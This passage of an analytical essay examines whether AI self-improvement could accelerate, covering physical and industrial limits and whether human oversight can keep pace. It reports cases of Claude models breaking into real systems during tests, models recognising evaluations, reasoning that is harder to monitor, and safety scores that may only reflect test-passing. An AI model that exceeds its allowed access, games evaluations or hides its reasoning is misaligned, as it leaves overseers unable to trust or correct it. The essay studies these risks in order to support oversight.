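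Cotra's own argument gives a reason to be cautious about extrapolating. If faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. AI could therefore do a larger share of a company's research every month while the company's models improved at a constant rate. For progress to keep accelerating, AI's contribution has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Whether it will depends on the returns to research, which nobody has estimated more precisely than 0.5 to 2.

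Others expect full automation to take much longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040. But he also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a large probability, given that governments would have about two years to prepare.

In its safety policy, Anthropic treats "dramatic acceleration" as a warning sign, defining it as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company's progress already meets this definition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had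 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

One year of faster progress is too little to establish sustained exponential self-improvement. It is also poor evidence that acceleration will stop, because people still do the most important parts of the research, and Amdahl's law predicts that the largest gains will come when AI takes over the last of those parts. The next year of scores should be more informative. If Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old rate while AI does a growing share of the research, friction is cancelling out the extra help. If the rate climbs to three or four times the old one without a matching rise in compute, the speed-up has started to compound.

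## Hardware, factories and physical limits

The speed-ups at Anthropic and OpenAI come from AI that helps people write and test software, but no program can do more calculations than its chips allow. Beyond some point, better AI requires people or robots to make chips, build factories and power plants, run experiments and gather data.

Benthall thought an explosion unlikely because an AI can rewrite its code without help but has to get hardware and data from the outside world. If each new supply takes more effort to get than the last, recalcitrance rises with intelligence. François Chollet similarly argued that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some experience of the world to master a new problem, but objected that nobody had shown it would need a lot. Getting that experience might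 take three days or three decades, and the sceptic's argument holds only if it takes closer to three decades.

AI could gain experience of ordinary jobs fairly quickly. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months. This assumes that AI could by then learn from examples about as efficiently as people do, and that companies would share knowledge that gives them an edge over competitors. Recordings also can't supply the results of experiments that nobody has done, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

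Some delays slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose successive rounds of improvement would take eight, four and two months. If gathering data makes every round 50% longer, they take twelve, six and three months, but each round is still half as long as the last. A delay that stays the same length however clever the AI becomes is a bigger obstacle to acceleration, and several of the delays in building hardware may be of this kind.

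### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways of using a finished model, all on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining to building factories.

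| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | many months to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | years to build a factory | 80% | 5 factors of ten on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's energy |

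The last column measures effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so twelve factors of ten, a trillionfold improvement, would take about twelve years at that pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a range of 6 to 16 factors of ten for the improvement still possible once AI has taken over AI research.

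The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design adds to that. In hardware research, each doubling of research has brought roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought estimates a 90% chance of eventual acceleration with all three loops running, leaving aside regulation and war. Forethought admits that these numbers are very rough. But if they are anywhere near right, an end to software improvements might only delay an explosion until robots can build factories.

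Forethought finds three scenarios fairly plausible. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, starting with a burst that lasts months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so progress never noticeably slows. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold before slowing down, and hardware drives progress later. In the gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only as industry expands. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips, probably in the United States. An industrial explosion would spread power more widely, because it would need mines, power plants and factories in many countries.

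### How short can a pass get?

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a process with delays advances in steps. Ord proves that these steps make singular growth much harder to achieve.

Each pass round the loop adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can become infinite only after infinitely many passes. If every pass takes at least three months, at most 40 fit into ten years, and growth cannot be singular however much each pass adds. A singularity requires the gains to add up to infinity while the lengths of the passes add up to a finite time. Passes of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shorten quickly enough, since they add up to two years, but passes of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total.

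Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In 1985, Solomonoff imagined AI researchers running on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years. The table below uses the same sequence until a pass takes three months, then keeps every later pass at three months. Ability starts at 1.

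| Time | Passes finished | If each pass adds 1 | If each pass doubles ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 years | 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 5 years | 9 | 10 | 512 |
| 6 years | 13 | 14 | 8,192 |
| 10 years | 29 | 30 | 537 million |

If a pass could take less than three months, ability would become infinite after four years in both columns, even the one where each pass adds only 1 point. With the three-month minimum, a fixed gain per pass eventually produces linear growth of 4 points a year, and a fixed percentage gain eventually produces exponential growth that multiplies ability by 16 every year.

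A floor doesn't rule out growth faster than exponential. If each pass squared ability, ability would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in a year. It would eventually exceed any exponential but still be finite on every date. The right-hand column uses the fixed percentage gain that Ord finds plausible. It shows most of the path he describes, from an exponential at human speed to a much faster one at machine speed.

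The table leaves out the plateau at the end of the path. If the ceiling were one million and growth slowed as ability approached it, as in the logistic equation, the system would reach half the ceiling a little before the end of year eight and 99% of it before the end of year ten. So even with both a floor and a ceiling, ability would rise from 8 to about half a million in a little over four years.

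In 2025, companies needed about three months to train a leading AI model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. In one version of its model, software reaches infinity after 5 months if improvements take effect at once, but after 16 months if AI has to be retrained and training runs initially take 100 days. The paper concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

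The model still reaches infinity because it treats retraining as continuous and sets no minimum time for each round. Ord's assumption that training time would eventually stop falling seems more realistic. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Those figures would be more useful than another benchmark score for judging how fast the loop can run.

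### Factories that build factories

Chip production has the longest passes, but it may not be slow by ordinary economic standards. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all the work people do, including operating robots. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds to work out how quickly the whole system could produce another copy of itself.

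Today's economy takes decades to double because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Extra factories would be of little use without workers to run them. If factories could make their own workers, almost all output could go into building more factories, and the economy would double in about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

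This growth is exponential but doesn't depend on research. Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so arguments about ideas getting harder to find don't apply. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would matter little. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

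Growth would be slower at first because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

The one-year figure is a maximum for an economy devoted almost entirely to its own expansion, not a forecast. It also depends on AI that doesn't exist, and Binder reports that he tried and failed to automate his own job. But his calculation gives an estimate of how much time factories would take, and that time is short enough to be worrying. A country with a two-year head start in such an economy would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

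Faster growth would need better technology, which also has physical limits. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* considers how quickly a power plant could generate as much energy as it took to build. The minimum time depends on how much material the plant needs and how much energy it takes to produce each kilogram, and neither can fall to zero.

Forethought notes that biology has already achieved doubling times well below a year. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total number of brains, in days, though a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. Yudkowsky asked why an AI that could design its own proteins, and so build biological machinery, would still need most of human industry. If such a technology worked, the tables of American industry would be a poor guide. But nobody has built it, and the speed at which flies multiply doesn't show how to make computers that do the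 same.

### The ceilings, from nearest to farthest

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains where estimates like those in the table of loops come from, starting with algorithms. A human brain does roughly 10²⁴ calculations during a lifetime of learning. If training the first AI to match the most capable people takes 10²⁹ calculations, the brain learns about 100,000 times as efficiently, which leaves room for software to improve by at least that much.

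The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their time studying, much of their learning material is poor, and evolution worked within biological constraints. Davidson and his co-authors think this leaves room for another 4 to 12 factors of ten of improvement, for a total of 9 to 17. The first five are based on an existing example, the brain, though its calculations are difficult to count, and the rest are closer to guesswork. Ord adds that the best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible algorithm, so progress could stall until someone found a different approach.

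Chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, which is a little over two factors of ten. Further gains would need a new technology, and would eventually be limited by Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. Under this limit, one joule of energy allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. At roughly ten erasures per calculation, a chip at the limit could do 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, against about 10¹³ today. This leaves room for around six and a half factors of ten of improvement, including the two that present designs could provide. Computers that never erased information could in principle do better still.

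The energy supply also limits AI's growth, but that limit is too high to protect people. When Davidson and colleagues were writing, AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising this share a hundredfold and using solar power to raise the total energy supply 3,000-fold would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more. But 3,000 times today's energy use is roughly a third of all the sunlight that hits the Earth, and people would have lost most of their farmland long before AI used that much.

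Collecting everything the Sun emits would add about nine more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, AI would need other stars, and Ord describes this expansion as "slow and cubic". Even expansion at the speed of light allows at most cubic growth, which corresponds to r = 2/3 in the growth equation. After 1,000 years the next doubling would take about 260 years, and after 10,000 years about 2,600. In practice growth would slow further, because our galaxy is a fairly thin disc and the expansion would soon run out of stars above and below.

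Sandberg's proof that growth must eventually be slower than exponential is correct, but it applies to a civilisation that has already used up the Sun.

### Local votes and missing chips

The physical limits on AI in 2026 are much more mundane. On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of these votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Mahoney attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution (2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

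Votes like these can slow the growth of compute, but companies keep the chips they already have, and the software loop can run on those. Builders can also look for a town that will accept them. Binder expects the same with robots, since a state that bans them would lose the factories and profits to its neighbors.

A shortage of chips can hold back a company. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot paused new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model because it lacked the computing power to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

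If a longer shortage doubled the time between a company's major releases, but each release still brought the same improvement, whether a fixed amount or a fixed percentage, the company's progress would continue at half the speed. The shortage would delay progress substantially without capping it. It would also increase the lead of any rivals that kept their chips, so it might not reassure someone who worries mainly about one project getting far ahead of the rest.

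### Does a limit make AI safe?

Some sceptics argue that AI can't become very dangerous because it can't improve without limit. Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* calls this kind of argument "bounded, therefore harmless" and parodies it with the claim that a flame-retardant suit should be enough protection from a supernova, because a supernova's energy isn't infinite. Yudkowsky made the same reply to Chollet. He accepted that no mind can expand faster than light and that exponential growth must end when it runs out of atoms and usable energy, but thought it would be a mistake to stop worrying for that reason.

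Yudkowsky is right that "limited" doesn't imply "safe", but the danger depends on where the limit lies. A candle has limited energy and is safe to stand near. A sceptic can argue that AI will reach a limit well before those set by physical constants such as the speed of light. If it levels off slightly above human ability, that would make a large difference to the risk.

In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a computational neuroscientist argues that computing hardware is already reaching its limits after decades of exponential growth. They accept that better algorithms had been exponentially reducing the compute needed for a given result, with no sign of levelling off by 2020, but think algorithms will probably reach their limits too. They expect AI to level off at about the ability of a very intelligent, very knowledgeable person.

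The estimates above partly support this. A 200-fold improvement in present chips is not much when effective compute grows tenfold a year. The human brain is the strongest evidence that better algorithms are possible, but it shows only that a machine could learn as efficiently as a person.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a higher ceiling on intelligence is that human brains are all nearly the same size and design. We can therefore infer little about the cleverest possible mind from the cleverest person who ever lived, just as we can infer little about people from the cleverest chimpanzee. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying human games, and became far better than any human player. The best human players were therefore well short of the limit in Go. We can infer much less from this about how quickly an AI could become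 superhuman at chemistry or engineering, since a computer can play millions of games of Go without interacting with the physical world.

I doubt anyone can justify confidence in a ceiling just above human level, but the case for a ceiling thousands of times higher is also weak.

Even if AI systems stopped getting cleverer, their combined power could also keep growing. A chip that did 200 times as many calculations per joule could run 200 times as many systems on the same electricity.

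The time it takes to reach a ceiling matters as much as its height. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times the effective compute at which AI matches the best people. At the recent pace of tenfold growth a year, AI would reach it in three years, and at ten times that pace, in less than four months. If the increase had to come entirely from building more chips, at one doubling every one or two years, it would take ten to twenty years. If effective compute grew linearly, adding its starting amount each year, it would take 999 years.

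An explosion that depended on factories would also be much easier to see coming. Mines, power plants and chip factories need land, permits and electricity, and voters can object to them, as they did in November. A better training method needs none of these, and a company could use one for months before outsiders knew.

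## How steady growth can outrun human tracking

Steady AI progress can be dangerous if people cannot keep track of it. Keeping track means measuring what AI can do, understanding why it behaves as it does, and responding in time. Even a company's own staff may need months to find out what a new model can do, and this delay matters more the further AI advances in the meantime.

### A decade of progress every year

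Let A(t) be AI ability at time t if people did all the research. If AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else, ability follows A(10t) instead. Linear growth stays linear, but its slope is ten times as steep. Exponential growth stays exponential, but a doubling that took a year now takes about five weeks. An S-curve levels off at the same height in a tenth of the time. Ord uses this substitution to argue that AI research could become dangerously fast "even just with a linear speed-up".

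If a government took two years to write a rule about AI while AI progressed at ten times its old pace, AI would make twenty years' worth of progress before the rule took effect. It would be like starting to draft a rule in 2006, long before anyone had built a modern language model, and having it take effect in 2026.

If the government also worked ten times faster, it would finish in about ten weeks, and nothing would be lost. The argument therefore holds only if some things speed up more than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert,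 who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

To isolate the problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse then imagine that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the time to think about the same inventions.

Institutions can be slow even when everyone wants them to hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the first Covid vaccine in the United States. Regulators held a key meeting on emergency authorisation almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster paperwork would not have shortened the notice period. A government can change its own rules, but this one exists partly to give other people time to prepare.

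Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside AI companies, and society's efforts to understand what is happening and respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only that human decisions would struggle to keep up with faster progress. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall, since it would also bring cures and wealth sooner.

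Nobody has measured a speed-up of AI progress close to tenfold. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twofold, on well-specified tasks. At that pace, a two-year rule would span four years of progress at the old rate, which is a problem for whoever writes the rule, but a much smaller one than a tenfold speed-up would create.

### The gap and the delay

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the comparison as a subtraction:

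G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that have serious consequences. C_control stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrain and interrupt AI systems. To see how the gap G between them behaves, suppose that both could be measured on one scale, with tracking as the measure of control.

If AI and tracking start level, and AI gains 10 points a year while tracking gains 6, the gap grows by 4 points a year and reaches 20 after five years. If tracking instead grows as fast as AI but is always six months behind, the gap stays at 5 points, which is AI's yearly gain multiplied by the half-year delay.

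The table adds two cases in which AI advances ten times faster and tracking doesn't adapt. Growth is linear in every row.

| AI's gain per year | Tracking | Gap after 5 years | How far behind tracking is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | gains 6 a year | 20 | 2 years |
| 10 | keeps pace, six months late | 5 | 6 months |
| 100 | gains 6 a year | 470 | 4.7 years |
| 100 | keeps pace, six months late | 50 | 6 months |

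The gap in points depends on the chosen scale, as any measure of AI ability does. The delay in the last column is the time between the date AI gained a given ability and the date people became able to deal with it, so it is the same on any scale.

Suppose existing safeguards work until AI is 30 points ahead. They last seven and a half years in the first row and indefinitely in the second. If AI suddenly starts gaining a steady 100 points a year, they fail in under four months in both cases, without any further acceleration.

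*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't offer a threshold like this, and it warns against taking the subtraction literally. Nobody has a common scale for ability and control. Even with one, a widening gap would not by itself show that people had lost control, because the safeguards might still be sufficient, and a constant gap could already be unsafe. A single score could also hide a fatal weakness, since better monitoring of chatbots doesn't protect a power station. A slow response does no harm if existing restrictions already cover the new ability, or if a company waits to deploy it.

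The numbers therefore show what could happen under linear growth, and the evidence about real safeguards has to come from elsewhere.

A sceptic could reply that linear growth gets easier to follow over time, because each new system is more like the one before. An AI that gains 10 points a year improves by 10% in the year after it reaches 100 points, but by only 1% in the year after it reaches 1,000. This is a good reply if tracking stays six months behind, because the 5 points that people haven't caught up with shrink from 5% of the system's ability to 0.5%.

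People can lose track of AI's abilities even under steady growth if their tracking improves more slowly than AI does. If both start at 100 points, and AI gains 10 a year while tracking gains 6, people will have lost track of 13% of AI's ability after five years and 20% after ten. That share keeps rising towards 40%, even though AI's percentage growth falls every year. Even a small share might include the one ability that matters, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks.

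### What tests and reviews have missed

Much of the public evidence about tracking concerns Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders review them. Its mistakes are therefore easier to see than those of companies that disclose less.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models (the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with the rating as a best guess, but they attribute the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

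The review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, but its reasoning is important to the question of growth. An argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm holds only until a more capable model arrives. Exponential progress would produce a dangerous model sooner than slow linear progress, but any progress that continues past the dangerous level will eventually produce one, and something else has to be keeping people safe by then.

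Experience with released models provides some reassurance, but it accumulates slowly. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, it also accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk of the same model automating research, based on evidence from after the release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

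AI can't make six weeks of public use pass faster. If research ran at ten times its old pace, those six weeks would cover more than a year of progress at the old pace, and the model under observation might be badly out of date before anyone could call it safe. Companies could wait for the evidence before building the next model, but that would slow progress to less than ten times the old pace.

A lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking skill in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, which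 involved an early version of Opus 4.6, had happened in January. Staff found it only in August, when they were gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticed that the earlier search had missed some transcripts.

METR was writing about public use in March, and this happened in a private test, so its statement was not wrong. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew at the time that an early version of the same model had broken into a real system two months earlier.

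Other problems went unnoticed for longer. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and raised its estimate of an earlier chemical and biological risk as a result. The post also reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated: models did too well on them for the scores to be very informative. METR's time horizons had the same problem near the top of its old set of tasks. People can't track progress with a saturated test, even if that progress remains linear.

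Models often recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have hidden abilities or that their abilities change suddenly with scale.

### An unreliable speedometer

People have trouble measuring both the pace of progress and its results. Anthropic treats progress at twice the old rate as a warning sign, so it matters whether the company has reached that rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested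 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic and its critics mostly agreed about the facts, which is somewhat encouraging. But outsiders who relied on the public wording would have thought the warning sign was further away than Anthropic's own staff did. The confidential evidence was not clear either. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

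Ord adds that whether growth will become singular depends on how ability affects progress at every level of ability, including those no system has reached. Without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period therefore cannot confirm an explosion or rule one out. Real measurements are also noisy, and near the boundaries between kinds of growth, small differences have large effects.

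If people wait to act until the data show that growth is exponential, AI might by then have been beyond their ability to manage for years. They can at least try to measure the current pace and their own delays without knowing the eventual shape of the curve.

### Understanding what models are doing

The simplest way to find out why a model did something is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this may be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

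Tracking improved in all the cases above, if only slowly. But if better models are harder to read, tracking can get worse while AI gets better. If tracking lost 2 points a year while AI gained 10, the gap would reach 60 points after five years instead of 20.

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model to try to avoid relying on what it writes. For years, Anthropic's team mainly wanted a full explanation of how its models work. Lindsey says the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in 2025.

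The change came partly because a full explanation has proved difficult and partly because tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are working better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools. People may be able to detect deception without understanding everything else inside a model. Still, the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. If models' written reasoning becomes uninformative before then, people will have lost one way of checking models without having a replacement ready.

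### Finding problems faster than people fix them

Software security shows what can happen when AI speeds up one step and people still do the next. AI can now find flaws in widely used programs very quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page links to a public dashboard of flaws the company's models have found. Someone who maintains the program, often a volunteer, then has to check each report, write a fix and release it. If AI reports ten flaws a week in one program and its maintainer has time to fix one, the backlog grows by nine every week.

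After a year, 468 flaws remain unfixed, and the backlog has grown at a constant rate. Better detection doesn't necessarily improve protection, and a list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker.

Laws take much longer than software fixes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they added such rules before the Act entered into force in August 2024. As The Next Web reported, the Commission's powers to inspect these models and fine their developers began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

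Some of that time was deliberate, to give companies a chance to comply. Legislators can also adapt a law while they are writing it, as they did here. Even so, AI went from having few users to having a billion before the main enforcement powers existed.

The next table shows how much progress would occur during several of these delays at ten times the old pace.

| What took time | Delay | Progress at ten times the pace |
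|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 1 month | 10 months' worth |
| METR's review of misalignment risk from July's models | 3 months | 2.7 years' worth |
| Finding the January break-in | 7 months | 6 years' worth |
| Noticing the gap in Anthropic's classifiers | 11 months | 9 years' worth |
| From the proposed AI Act to powers over general-purpose models | 5 years and 3 months | 53 years' worth |

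These examples of delay are not a fair sample, since problems that people caught at once attract less attention. They also call for different remedies. A regulator can hire more staff or shorten a consultation, but it's much harder to speed up the discovery of a mistake that nobody is looking for.

### AI that checks AI

AI can speed up tracking too. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed all of them. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

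In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met this goal in October, almost three months early. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on tests of ten kinds of failure, such as deception and privacy violations. It found improvements for all ten without making the models less capable.

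So tracking may also speed up as AI accelerates. How much AI can help depends on what takes up the time. Suppose a six-month delay consists of four months of testing and two months of people discussing the results and deciding what to do. If AI makes the testing ten times faster, the delay falls to 2.4 months. With AI gaining 100 points a year, the gap then falls from 50 to 20, which is within the imaginary safeguards' limit of 30. But if testing takes only one of the six months, the delay falls only to 5.1 months and the gap is still more than 42.

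Amdahl's law applies to tracking as well as research. Companies have a strong commercial reason to remove the slow human steps from AI research, but tracking needs some of those steps because its purpose is to let people understand the evidence and decide. If they no longer have time to do that, faster testing hasn't kept them in control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that human approval becomes a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, and the power to change the outcome. It also notes that people don't have to review every action, since automatic checks and limited permissions can save their attention for the decisions that matter.

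The checks may also be unreliable. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, which used AI agents, missed the January transcripts. The company accepts that the success of alignment research is extremely hard to measure, so its experiment used tests of known failures. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when models do well on such tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made them safer or just taught them to pass. AI can speed up research by optimising a score, but in safety research this may produce false confidence if the score doesn't measure safety.

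Cotra thinks the field has no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. She also thinks companies' claims are too vague for outsiders to verify, so the first need is much more published evidence. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports Anthropic's October announcement that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over whether they publish their risk analysis. This should help outsiders find problems sooner, though the heavy redactions in METR's November report show that the public may still not see the evidence available to those six people.

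### Slowing down

Developers can also close the gap by slowing training. Cotra notes that by late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

These decisions are good evidence against the idea that nobody can interrupt AI development. In the gap model, a pause can reduce AI's gain to zero while tracking catches up. If AI is 20 points ahead and tracking keeps gaining 6 a year, catching up would take a little over three years. A three-month pause would close only 1.5 of those points.

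A company will slow down for the sake of safety only if it notices a problem, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't prevent its developer from using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. If that is right, cancelling a release leaves much of the danger unless the developer also restricts how its own staff and agents use the model. A company may also worry that if it stops alone, its rivals will carry on.

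Ord suggests that laws or industry standards could limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a month, or require pauses when AI reaches certain levels. A monthly limit would control the pace directly, whether growth was linear or exponential. But regulators would have to choose a scale for measuring ability, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue for one that made their progress look slower.

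A limit based on time would avoid this. For example, a rule could bar a company from using a new model, even internally, until outsiders had reviewed the previous one. Tracking would then never fall more than one model behind, though it could still fail if the jump between two models were large enough. METR's review of July's models appeared 97 days after the date it covered. If every review took that long, a company could introduce at most four models a year.

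## Jumps, plateaus and uneven progress

A rule that makes companies wait for a review between models works best if each model is only a little better than the last, but progress is often less regular. It can jump, when one system does far better than people would have expected from earlier progress. It can stall for years and then come in a burst. It can also be uneven, with AI improving enormously at one kind of work and hardly at all at another.

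Jumps, plateaus and uneven progress can all occur when growth is slow overall, and fast growth can be smooth. A technology that stalls for ninety years and then improves tenfold in ten has grown by an average of only about 2.3% a year over the century. Progress is uneven whenever some abilities improve more slowly than others, even if all of them improve slowly.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the past trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the machine is 95 years early. If the record had been rising by 40 units a year, the same machine would have arrived on time.

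### One step or five

Suppose two AI systems start at 0 points and reach 100 within five years. One gains 20 points every June. The other gains nothing until June of the fourth year, when it gains all 100 at once. People test both systems every December. An AI system becomes dangerous at 70 points.

| December test | Equal annual steps | One step in year four |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 40 | 0 |
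| Year 3 | 60 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 80 | 100 |
| Year 5 | 100 | 100 |

Both systems average 20 points a year, and both pass 70 in the same June. Anyone who extends the steady system's line after its second test can see the danger 18 months ahead. The other system scores 0 on three tests in a row, and the testers learn that it is dangerous six months after it becomes so. If preparing takes a year, people can be ready six months early for the steady system but will be 18 months late for the jump.

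Monthly tests would reveal the jump within one month instead of six, but they wouldn't give any warning, because there is nothing to see beforehand. Slower average progress wouldn't help either. If the example took fifty years instead of five, the average would be only 2 points a year, but the step would be just as sudden.

A jump isn't worse in every way. If AI were dangerous at 10 points, the steady system would pass that level in its first June, before anyone had tested it, while the one that jumps would give people three more years. The example also assumes that the score is the only clue, but real developers often know they are trying something new.

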